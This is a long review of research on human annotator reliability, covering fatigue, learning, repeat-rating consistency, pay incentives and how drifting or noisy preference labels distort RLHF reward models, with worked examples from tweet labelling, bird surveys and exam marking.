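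The researchers also looked for "autopilot", in which a rater repeats the same label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students. This may well be a sign of inattention, but the runs are short enough that a change in the mix of labels could also explain them. Labels in random order would have an average run of about 1.6 if they had the proportions of the finished data set, and about 1.8 if only 5% were positive and the rest were split evenly between negative and neutral. A few more political tweets in the later batches, or a gradual change in how the students told the labels apart, could lengthen the runs even if the students considered every tweet carefully.

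The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Matching pairs of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and a similar sense of the borderline cases, with no other sessions in between to shift their judgment. This could explain some of the gap between the last two rows. It explains the first two rows much less well, because people's energy and standards are unlikely to change so much within an hour and then hardly at all over the rest of the day.

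Three students who worked separately also labelled each of 901 tweets within the same minute as one another, which is odd. They would have had to start together and keep the same pace. If one student took ten seconds per tweet and another took eleven, they would be a minute apart after 60 tweets. Most likely, they sometimes sat down to work together, and students in the same room may talk about a puzzling tweet. The researchers report that the students labelled independently and couldn't see one another's labels, and the timestamps don't prove otherwise. But if the students did confer, the early agreement was artificially high, and part of the later fall only reflects the end of the shared sessions.

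The data fit this explanation fairly well. The average time between a tweet's first and last label was under a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. If agreement depended only on timing, a batch in which every tweet took more than a day to receive all its labels would have a kappa of 0.65, not far above the seventh batch's actual 0.60.

However, timing is hard to separate from progress through the project. Most of the widely spaced labels presumably come from later batches, so if the students were getting careless, that would itself have lowered the 0.65. Comparing quick and slow tweets within a single batch would be more informative. Having the students relabel some of the early tweets alone would have been better still.

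The university calendar could explain both. The fifth batch, where agreement dropped most, coincided with end-of-term tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Students under pressure might well have labelled whenever they could find time and given the work less thought.

### Declines within a single session

Hata and colleagues' curves are too coarse to show a rater tiring after an hour. The CIFAR-10H image labels are better for this because they record the order in which each rater sorted the 200 photographs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* compared each rater's accuracy on the first 100 photographs with their accuracy on the second 100. Only 18 of the 2,571 raters (0.7%) dropped by more than ten percentage points. If every rater had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance alone would produce roughly one drop of that size, so most of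 the 18 probably did get worse.

The researchers picked three of the 18 raters for their clear accuracy curves. One was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another fell to about 15% correct for a short stretch halfway through and then recovered completely, which looks more like distraction than fatigue. Some of the other 15 raters were close to guessing for most of the session, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

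Half of the 18 passed the project's gold questions. Ten such questions spread over 200 photographs can easily miss a bad patch of 20.

Fatigue may take longer to build up than a session of 200 small photographs. The same paper cites a study by Vosshenrich and colleagues of 117,402 radiology reports by trainee doctors. As the day went on, the trainees' drafts generally became less similar to the final versions, which senior staff had reviewed. Similarity rose again around midday, but less so towards the end of the week. One would expect fatigue to ease after a break. However, similarity is only a rough measure of accuracy, since senior staff may also change correct wording.

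### Raters who learn on the job

Raters can also improve, and a company may have trouble recognising it. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. They chose from 20 techniques of influence, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions, the target's reactions and the possible consequences. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 175 over the next two weeks. In the final week they labelled the original 30 again from scratch.

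By then they were faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and more confident in their answers. Their chance-corrected agreement with one another went from 0.319 to 0.327, which wasn't a significant change. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts and stayed at about 0.29 among everyone else.

Agreement stayed nearly constant even though raters revised many of their labels. The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average raters kept only about 65% of their original choices. They kept techniques with an obvious outward sign, such as flattery, about three-quarters of the time. They kept "liking", a vaguer category, only 41% of the time, and often replaced it with something more specific. Low agreement with one's own earlier labels is usually considered a sign of poor rating, but a rater who has learned a distinction should change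 some old answers.

The dialogues had no answer key, so it is harder to tell whether the new answers were better. Markiewicz and colleagues trained AI models separately on the first and last rounds and tested how well each model predicted the raters' labels from the weeks in between. They scored the overlap between the predicted techniques and the raters' choices, with 1 as a perfect match. A model given 30 examples from the first round scored 0.521, and one given 30 from the last round scored 0.536. With only three examples, the difference almost vanished. A second model, fine-tuned on the labels, scored 0.268 with the first round and 0.275 with the last.

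These gains are small, and they don't necessarily mean that the later labels were more correct. The same people produced the test labels, so a model could score higher just by learning conventions the group had settled into. The researchers also held a meeting after the first round to answer questions about the work. They avoided discussing particular dialogues, but the final round and the test labels both came after that meeting.

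The raters also found the final round more demanding. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 51 to 61, and they rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues take this as a sign of learning, since people who know more notice more of their own mistakes. It could equally be tiredness after four weeks of similar dialogues. In their written answers, the experts listed 3.3 possible consequences per dialogue in the final round, up from 2.3. This is evidence against satisficing, which one would normally suspect when raters work faster and under greater strain. The non-experts' figure barely rose from 2.5, so the case that they improved is much weaker.

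### When bird counters change and the birds do not

Bird surveys show what can happen when nobody accounts for observers' learning. In the North American Breeding Bird Survey, skilled volunteers follow the same 24.5-mile route each year, making 50 stops and counting every bird they see or hear during three minutes at each one. Biologists use the counts to estimate whether each species' population is growing or shrinking.

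Kendall, Peterjohn and Sauer (1996), in *First-Time Observer Effects in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, recalculated the survey's population trends without each volunteer's first year on a route. The average trend fell for 415 of 459 species, by 1.8 percentage points a year on average. Volunteers had counted too few birds in their first year, which made their later counts look like population growth. Over 20 years, an error of that size could make a species that had lost about 30% of its numbers appear stable. The median change was only 0.28 points a year in the survey's usual analysis, which gives less weight to routes with imprecise trends.

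Kendall and colleagues couldn't tell whether the volunteers had become better at recognising songs or at counting quickly, or had just remembered which birds lived near which stop. Recognising songs better helps on every route, but knowing the stops doesn't help a volunteer who moves to a new one. The difference would matter to an AI company because a rater's knowledge of one set of instructions may likewise be of little use on the next project.

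The pool of volunteers changed as well. Sauer, Peterjohn and Link (1994), in *Observer differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, found that for many species, volunteers in later years counted more birds than those in earlier years. An analysis that ignored who was counting would therefore overestimate population trends for those species.

Over a career the effect reverses. Farmer, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *Observer aging and long-term avian survey data quality*, used the same survey and an atlas of Ontario birds. In the atlas, observers over 50 were significantly less likely than those under 40 to detect 13 of 43 species, and were not significantly more likely to detect any species. The researchers had to estimate many ages from public sources such as naturalists' newsletters, so they left out people who seemed to be in their forties. In the Breeding Bird Survey, they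 used years of service as a stand-in for age and adjusted for real changes in bird numbers in each region. For most groups of species, the expected count fell by 34% to 67% over 39 years of service, or roughly 1% to 3% a year, which is too little to notice from one season to the next.

Hearing loss alone can't explain the drop in counts. It would have reduced counts of birds with high-pitched songs the most, but the largest drop was among birds with low, varied songs. Farmer and colleagues suggest that memory, eyesight and mental speed may also play a part.

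The first-year effect could easily appear in AI testing. Suppose a company asks the same raters to score each new version of a model out of ten. If the raters get better at spotting factual errors over the first few weeks, the second version will look worse than it is. The company could mistake the raters' improvement for a flaw in the model unless it also had them rescore some of the old version's answers.

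### Examination markers

Examiners who mark written and spoken exams resemble AI raters more than bird counters do. They are paid to apply detailed instructions to other people's answers, often on a tight schedule.

The University of Bristol report *Changes in the severity of marking* (2009) used quality checks from a national English writing test in England, which compared each marker's scores with "true" marks from a panel of experts. For most markers and tasks, severity didn't change significantly from one check to the next. On the shorter writing task, though, markers gradually became more lenient. By the fifth check, experienced markers were giving a quarter of a mark more than at the start, and new markers half a mark more. Experienced markers had started 0.4 of a mark too harsh and new markers 0.9, so this drift brought both groups closer to the experts.

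The markers knew these were checks and that they could lose the job if they did badly. They may have been less careful with ordinary scripts, which the researchers couldn't examine.

Individual raters can also change more than the average does. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that the accuracy of individual essay markers varied significantly over time, even though novices, experienced markers and team leaders were about equally accurate overall. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, tracked how severely raters scored from one round of testing to the next. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics, became slightly harsher for short English answers, and showed mixed results for essays. The combined effect on students was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide, according to *A New Study Examines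 Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary by the testing company, Measurement Inc.

General leniency should matter even less for preference labels, because a rater who becomes more generous to both answers in a pair will still prefer the same one. But a rater who comes to care more about tone and less about accuracy can start to prefer a different answer, and studies that measure only severity wouldn't detect that change.

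*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared four work schedules among 72 raters who scored spoken answers for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The schedules differed in the length of the day and of each unbroken session. Of roughly 14,000 recordings, 5,446 had a known correct score. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter days or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. A six-hour day in three two-hour sessions gave the best accuracy and consistency.

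### Why the results differ

The TOEFL and Mechanical Turk results may differ because the raters had different amounts of freedom to stop. Ling and colleagues compared set shifts, whereas Hata and colleagues' raters could stop after any four-minute task. Tired raters who can stop often will, so the less accurate work they might have done never enters the data. Steady accuracy on Mechanical Turk is therefore weak evidence that people don't tire. The Setswana students had some freedom over their hours, but they also had a fixed number of tweets to finish while their courses became more demanding. A contractor with a weekly quota is probably more like them than like the Mechanical Turk raters.

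The tasks also differed. A rater who looks at a photograph of a zebra will correctly say whether it has stripes in any week. Three people deciding whether a bitter-sounding tweet is negative or neutral have to share a convention, and each can change how they apply it without the others noticing. They could agree less in May than in March even if all three were just as careful. Choosing the better of two good chatbot answers is more like labeling the tweets. Checking an answer for a wrong date is more like labeling the photograph, so an AI company can rely more confidently on Hata and colleagues' results for that kind of work.

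Selection also favoured the larger study. Its raters had strong approval records, it followed only those who had already done 100 tasks, and anyone who disliked the work could leave without holding up the project. The Setswana project needed all three students for every tweet, and one of them could have caused the entire fall in agreement. If the other two had gone on agreeing 94% of the time, the third would only have had to match each of them on 55% of tweets. If one of Hata and colleagues' 657 description writers had got worse by the same amount, the average would have moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. AI companies that replace large crowds with a handful of specialists will therefore depend much more on how each specialist's work changes, and they will find it harder to let a struggling one go.

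## Repeat ratings of AI answers, and what unstable labels do to a model

A company that depends on a few specialists needs to know how consistent each one's judgments are. The simplest way to find out is to show a rater the same pair of answers twice, but researchers seldom do this.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language processing, for studies that measured repeat agreement. They found 56 among more than 80,000 papers, which is very few even though the measure is irrelevant to many of them. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen didn't make clear how long raters waited before judging an item again. Most of the others apparently repeated items within one session, when raters may remember their first answers.

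Two of the 56 papers compared different intervals between ratings, one from a week to a month and the other from a few minutes to a few days. Both found that raters contradicted themselves more often after longer gaps. This could be because their standards gradually changed or because their memory of the first rating faded.

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Very few of the ten had measured repeat agreement. One wondered if it meant checking your own work, and added, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Most did calculate agreement between raters, partly because outsiders expect to see it.

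### Judging the same answers three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the few direct tests on chatbot answers. The main study was about whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants took questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two answers to each, one that used their personal details and one that didn't. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

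Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%, compared with about 50% expected from random choices.

| First verdict | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

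The groups are so small that chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in six, though it makes sense that people would repeat strong preferences more often than weak ones. Despite this uncertainty, the researchers used only the strong verdicts to build and test their reward model.

The overall figure is also imprecise. If all 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the range is probably wider because only ten people supplied them. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" presumably counted as failing to repeat their preference, although that is a small change.

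Hired raters might do better or worse than these participants. The participants judged answers to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, which should have made choosing easier. But they were asked only which answer they would rather receive, while hired raters usually have written instructions to keep their judgments consistent.

Abercrombie and colleagues ran a somewhat larger test on other kinds of text. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74% of the time overall, ranging from 69% when judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective to 81% on a grammatical task, judging whether a word refers to something. Everyone was fairly inconsistent, with individual rates from 68% to 82%, so removing one or two careless people wouldn't have changed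 much. But the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so people would probably give the same label more often on ordinary items.

This inconsistency also limits how often different raters can agree. If two people have identical tastes and each repeats their own verdicts 74% of the time, they will also agree with each other only 74% of the time, because asking the second person is like asking the first person again. In this experiment, different raters disagreed on 33% of labels. About 26 of those 33 percentage points could come from raters' inconsistency with themselves, leaving about seven for differences between people.

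Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use this comparison to sort items. If raters disagree with one another but each gives the same answer again, the item is probably a matter of taste. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. The idea is sensible, but when two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, they often disagreed, and their final classifications didn't significantly match the pattern in the raters' labels.

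### Older agreement figures, and how people read the answers

Early figures from AI companies, such as those from Ziegler and colleagues' work at OpenAI, measure agreement between different people, not how consistently one person rates the same answer twice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues gave 63% agreement with its raters. These rates are mainly of historical interest, because the answers came from much weaker models than today's.

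De Langis and colleagues paid 300 people to judge 1,000 of Anthropic's old answer pairs again, with three people per pair. The new raters agreed with the original rater 59% of the time. The researchers blurred the text except where a rater pointed the mouse, to track what each person read.

Many raters decided before they finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. A rater who sees the same pair twice may therefore read different parts each time and make a different choice.

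Skimming didn't explain the disagreements between raters, though. Those who disagreed had covered about as much of the text as those who agreed, and had read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315). They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. This looks more like difficulty choosing than satisficing. However, each person judged only ten pairs, so the study can't show how reading habits change over weeks of work.

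### What a repeat rate of 68% implies

Suppose a rater has a settled preference in every pair but records the wrong answer with probability $e$, independently each time. Two verdicts on the same pair match if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{match}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2 = 1 - 2e(1-e)$$

A match rate of 0.68 gives $e = 0.20$. The rater changes sides on about one pair in three, but only one verdict in five is wrong, because the two verdicts differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong. Since the sample is small, the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which would put the error rate anywhere from about 31% down to 13%.

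The calculation assumes the two verdicts are independent. If some participants remembered their choices from three days earlier, they would have repeated them more often, and the true error rate would be higher than 20%.

It also assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. The same 68% would result if people had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, since half of the random choices would match by chance. In that case most of the changed verdicts wouldn't be errors, because there was no preference to get wrong. Two verdicts per pair can't separate these possibilities, but several more would help, because in the second case people would stick to one answer on some pairs and keep switching on others.

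The match rate alone also can't show drift, because it counts how many verdicts changed, not their direction. If random error is the only cause, raters should switch from the longer answer to the shorter one about as often as the reverse, however popular either kind is. The 24 changed verdicts in the test would then split roughly 12 to 12. A split of 19 to 5 would be hard to explain by chance and would suggest a growing preference for one kind of answer. To confirm that the change was lasting, raters would need to do another round of judgments later, preferably after a rest.

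### Answers without a preference behind them

The coin-tossing explanation has a long history in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no settled opinion, but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some ratings of AI answers also come from people without a settled opinion.

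PRISM is a data set in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases, such as the greeting. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a view on the spot, depending on which aspect came to mind. The answer about Kanye West, for instance, could seem either balanced or evasive. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the content of the replies, and nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. The 44 cases show that large swings happen, but not how often,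 because the researchers picked them for their differing scores.

The second data set, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Nobody rated the same request twice, but some requests were very similar. For three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. These comparisons measure sensitivity to wording, which is related to repeat agreement but not the same.

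Ghafouri and colleagues then found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages. The gap suggests that including inconsistent raters makes the combined verdicts more permissive. But the scale could produce some of the gap. A person who rates almost every dangerous request between 90 and 100 can't score two similar ones 15 points apart, so harsh raters may look consistent because their scores have little room to vary.

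The change in verdicts also doesn't show which verdicts were right. Filtering out inconsistent raters might remove careless people or people who see more nuance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

They also couldn't predict inconsistency well from raters' demographics, politics or psychological traits, so a company can't easily screen for it when hiring. They suggest hiding repeated items in the work instead, at 5% to 8% of each rater's total, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. But twenty repeats is too few to judge an individual fairly, because someone whose true repeat rate is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 90%. The repeats would be much more informative when pooled across a team.

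A low score wouldn't identify the cause either. Harvey and colleagues distinguish between a rater who ignores the instructions, instructions that don't cover the case, an item with too little information to judge, and a question that depends on personal values. They also mention that the wrong kind of person may be doing the rating. Retraining helps only when the rater ignores the instructions. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which managers often treated every disagreement as a rater's mistake and refused to pay large numbers of people, even though widespread disagreement more likely means that the task is unclear.

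### How random errors weaken a reward model

Suppose 80% of people really prefer answer A to answer B, but each rater records the wrong choice 20% of the time. A will receive 80% of the votes from people who prefer it, plus 20% of the votes from people who don't:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between the two answers' scores, and a 68% preference to a gap of 0.75. The reward model will still score A above B, but by only about half as much as it should.

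More generally, if a share $p$ of people prefer A and each label has a chance $e$ of being wrong, A's share of the labels will be $e + (1-2e)p$. This is above 50% whenever $p$ is, as long as $e$ is below 50%. With enough labels, random errors shrink the differences between answers but don't change their order if the error rate is the same for every pair.

They shrink the largest differences the most. A 95% preference becomes 77%, and the score gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21. The reward model is then less able to tell a serious fault from a minor one. Raters probably make fewer mistakes on one-sided pairs, as the small repeat test suggests, so the largest gaps should shrink less than this calculation implies.

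Random errors also make labels less informative, which matters when only a few people judge each pair. In the example, a majority of five raters would pick the more popular answer 94% of the time if nobody made mistakes, and 81% of the time with a 20% error rate. At that error rate, getting back to 94% would take about 17 raters. A company can hire that many for a small test set, but it would be expensive for a whole training set.

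### A change that raters share

Extra labels don't help if raters' preferences all move in the same direction. Suppose a team nearing the end of a long contract gradually comes to like short answers more, perhaps because they are quicker to read. In the Bradley-Terry model, this could add 0.6 to the score of every short answer. The table compares the effects of this shift and of random errors.

| Pair of answers | Originally prefer the long answer | With 20% random errors | After the shift towards short answers |
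|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer clearly better | 80% | 68% | 69% |
| Long answer slightly better | 60% | 56% | 45% |
| Short answer clearly better | 20% | 32% | 12% |

The two problems look almost the same in the first row but differ in the others. Random errors pull every result towards 50%, while the shift pulls every result towards the short answer and reverses the order of the close pair. With 20 labels, the reward model might still learn the original order for that pair by luck, but with 20,000 it will almost certainly learn the reversed order.

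A shift can persist after averaging even if it affects only some raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider the case where a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters in an altered state. If that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by $\delta$, the overall preference moves by $f\delta$. For example, a 15-point change in a fifth of the labels moves the overall preference by three points. If the two kinds of answer were equally popular before, the favoured kind now gets 53% of the labels and a score advantage of 0.12.

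That sounds negligible, but training can magnify it. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point while it learns to earn higher scores. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider, a score advantage of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer, relative to the other one, by

$$e^{\Delta r / \lambda}$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3. Two answers that the model would have given equally often would then appear in a ratio of more than three to one. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect. At $\lambda = 1$, the odds would change by only 13%.

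Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some preference labels and checking how often the model predicts them. This test could completely miss a shift in the raters' judgments. If the same raters produced the held-back labels under the same conditions, learning the shift would help the model score well. A better test would use labels from before the shift or from a separate group of people.

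Dividing the work among many raters may help less than it seems to, because people who work for the same vendor on the same schedule may make similar mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 would provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters if the correlation within each group were 0.1. They chose 0.1 for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation for preference labels. Correlation would make the average shift harder to measure, but not larger.

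### Human and synthetic labels over ten rounds

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, used human feedback to train a simulated two-legged figure, rather than a chatbot, over ten rounds. In each round, people compared 200 pairs of clips of the figure moving and chose the clip that better showed standing, walking or running. Fifty people judged each pair, and the researchers used 100 of the majority verdicts to update a reward model. For comparison, they trained other figures on synthetic labels, which a program produced from a fixed formula for good movement.

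The table gives each figure's performance relative to one that learned directly from the formula, which scores 1.

| Task | After round 1, human labels | After round 1, synthetic labels | After round 10, human labels | After round 10, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels were more useful at first, when the figure was moving almost at random. This may be partly because people could call two hopeless attempts equal, while the synthetic program always picked a winner. The two kinds of label then led to similar results until the final round, after which the figures trained on human labels did worse than those trained on synthetic labels.

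The feedback became less useful even though agreement between raters rose over the ten rounds, from a kappa of about 0.1 to 0.45. A manager who watched only kappa would have thought the feedback was improving.

Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, because the labels came from 2,033 people who could stop whenever they liked and contributed 138 each on average. Metcalf and colleagues think people found it harder to guide the figure once its movements were close to the target. The same could happen with chatbots as their answers improve. However, the rising agreement suggests at least some comparisons were becoming easier.

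The final scores also favour the synthetic labels, because the same formula produced those labels and measured success. People might have preferred movements that looked good but scored badly. Still, the figure that learned to walk from human labels ended up running, with both feet off the ground, so the raters had missed something important.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the reward model on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100. The low-agreement pairs gave the worst results on all three tasks. But the high-agreement pairs did worse than the random selection on standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), and only slightly better on running. Perhaps the high-agreement pairs were so obvious that the reward model learned little from them about close calls. A company that discards every disputed label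 could lose useful information along with the mistakes.

### A proposal for finding rater state bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional reassurance, and that models trained on these raters' labels may already respond that way to people in distress. The strain could come from disturbing material in the comparisons or from other work, such as screening violent content for the same vendor.

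They have no direct evidence that this happened. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and public reports don't show how many of them also supplied preference labels. Even if many did, that wouldn't show that the strain changed their choices.

The most direct check would use a company's own records. Analysts could use rater IDs and timestamps to see whether a person's choices change within a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether many raters change at the same time. They would have to adjust for new instructions, new model versions and a different mix of topics. If preferences were still stable, the hypothesis would be less likely.

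Outsiders rarely have such records, so the paper also proposes an audit of the finished models. An auditor would give each model 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic experiences, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Software would measure how soon each reply offers reassurance, how much it offers, and how quickly it moves on to advice. If the hypothesis is right, the extra reassurance should be concentrated in replies to people in distress, whereas a model that is warm in general should show it in every category.

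That pattern would be weak evidence about raters, because a company might deliberately train its chatbot to comfort people who are grieving or lonely. The planned pilot study compares three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. It can test whether the measurements work, but not whether strained human raters changed the model, because OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the new answers for Tulu 3's preference training.

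A controlled experiment would be more convincing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing ratings made under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because the material could harm participants. If researchers randomly assigned people to the two conditions and then gave everyone the same pairs to judge, a consistent difference between the groups would be direct evidence that working conditions can change preference labels.

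## Experiments on pay, bonuses and penalties

Researchers can vary pay in an experiment more easily than strain, and they have often done so on Mechanical Turk. A company can raise its raters' pay, change what it pays them for, add a bonus for accuracy or cut the rate partway through a project. These changes can have different effects, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Two predictions about reward

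Economists usually assume that people consider whether a reward is worth the extra effort, so rewarding good work should produce more of it. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) cites a well-known study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. Safelite became 44% more productive after it switched from paying installers by the hour to paying them per windscreen. It also had a policy that discouraged careless installation. An AI company would find such a policy harder to enforce, because a careless preference label is much harder to notice than a badly fitted windscreen.

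Some psychologists predict that people who start getting paid for something they enjoy may come to see it as a chore and lose interest, an effect known as *crowding out*. In a typical experiment, people work on a puzzle, some of them for a reward, and the researchers then watch whether they continue after the reward ends. In a 1999 meta-analysis of such studies, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan concluded that people who expected a tangible reward generally did less of the task afterwards, whereas praise tended to increase their interest. Critics, including Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger, replied that rewards reduced interest only under certain arrangements, and that a reward for meeting a standard could increase it.

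Much of this evidence concerns what people do after the reward ends. Paid raters rarely keep working without pay, so such evidence matters more to a project considering paying its volunteers than to an AI company whose raters took the job for the money.

Small rewards can also harm performance while they are being paid. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) summarises an experiment from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All", in which college students answered fifty questions from IQ tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved their scores, but students offered a very small bonus did worse than those offered none. Crowding out could explain this, since a very small bonus might reduce students' interest in the challenge without adding enough motivation to make up for it.

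Incentives may also affect quantity and quality differently. A 2014 meta-analysis by Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford found that incentives better predicted how much work people did, while their own interest in the work better predicted how well they did it. This is probably because output is easy to count and therefore easy to pay for. Paying for quality may still work. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's older review of 74 papers, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that paying for performance improved average results on tasks where trying harder helps.

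### Volunteers and paid raters on the same photographs

If pay damaged people's interest enough to affect their work, volunteers should label more accurately than paid raters. *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2022) describes a project on Louisiana's disappearing wetlands in which volunteers were more accurate. Healthy Gulf, an environmental organisation, showed people aerial photographs of 387 places and asked whether each contained a particular pattern, such as shoreline erosion or the effects of shipping. For the main set of photographs, the labellers were 835 volunteers and 156 Mechanical Turk raters. The Mechanical Turk raters each received $1.30 to label as many images as they liked.

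The volunteers' majority verdict matched the experts' on 89.6% of images, compared with 70.4% for the paid raters. Answering "no" every time would have scored 67.1%, so the paid raters' verdicts added little. The volunteers had cast about nine times as many votes per image, but they still scored 86.5% when Gandhi and colleagues counted only as many of their votes as the paid raters had cast.

A second set of photographs provides weaker evidence for the result. Experts checked only the images on which the two groups disagreed, and sided with the volunteers 74.6% of the time. Always answering "no" would have matched the experts on 75.9% of those images.

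The comparison can't isolate the effect of pay, because the study didn't randomly assign people to the two groups. Many volunteers came through environmental and citizen science organisations and probably cared about the wetlands or knew something about them. Unlike paid raters, volunteers could return to the project later, and more than half of the volunteers saw a counter showing how many images they had labelled. For the main set, most volunteers took part in the first half of 2021 and the paid raters in February 2022, and the website's appearance changed over that period.

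A few careless raters may also have caused much of the inaccuracy. When Gandhi and colleagues used a statistical method that gives unreliable raters less weight, the paid group's accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points on the main set but fell slightly on the second set.

The flat fee makes the result even harder to apply to AI companies, because it gave raters no financial reason to label more than one image or to label carefully. Paid raters still labelled an average of 106 images each across both sets, compared with 65 for volunteers without the counter. Some may have thought they had to label a certain number to get paid. In trials, paid raters who saw the counter seemed to take 387 as the required total, so the organisers removed the counter for paid raters.

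### Higher pay for the same work

The best-known experiment on the level of pay is by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts. In a talk reported by The Penn Gazette, Watts explained that participants put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order, which was difficult when traffic was slow because the pictures were only two seconds apart. People who were paid more did more work, but no more accurately. The magazine also mentions a bonus for accuracy, but *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes the payment as a fixed amount per completed task.

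An economist should expect this result when the payment per task is fixed, because someone who spends longer on one task earns nothing extra and has less time for the next. Mason and Watts also found that better-paid participants set a higher figure for fair pay, always above what they were getting, so they may have felt no more generously treated than anyone else.

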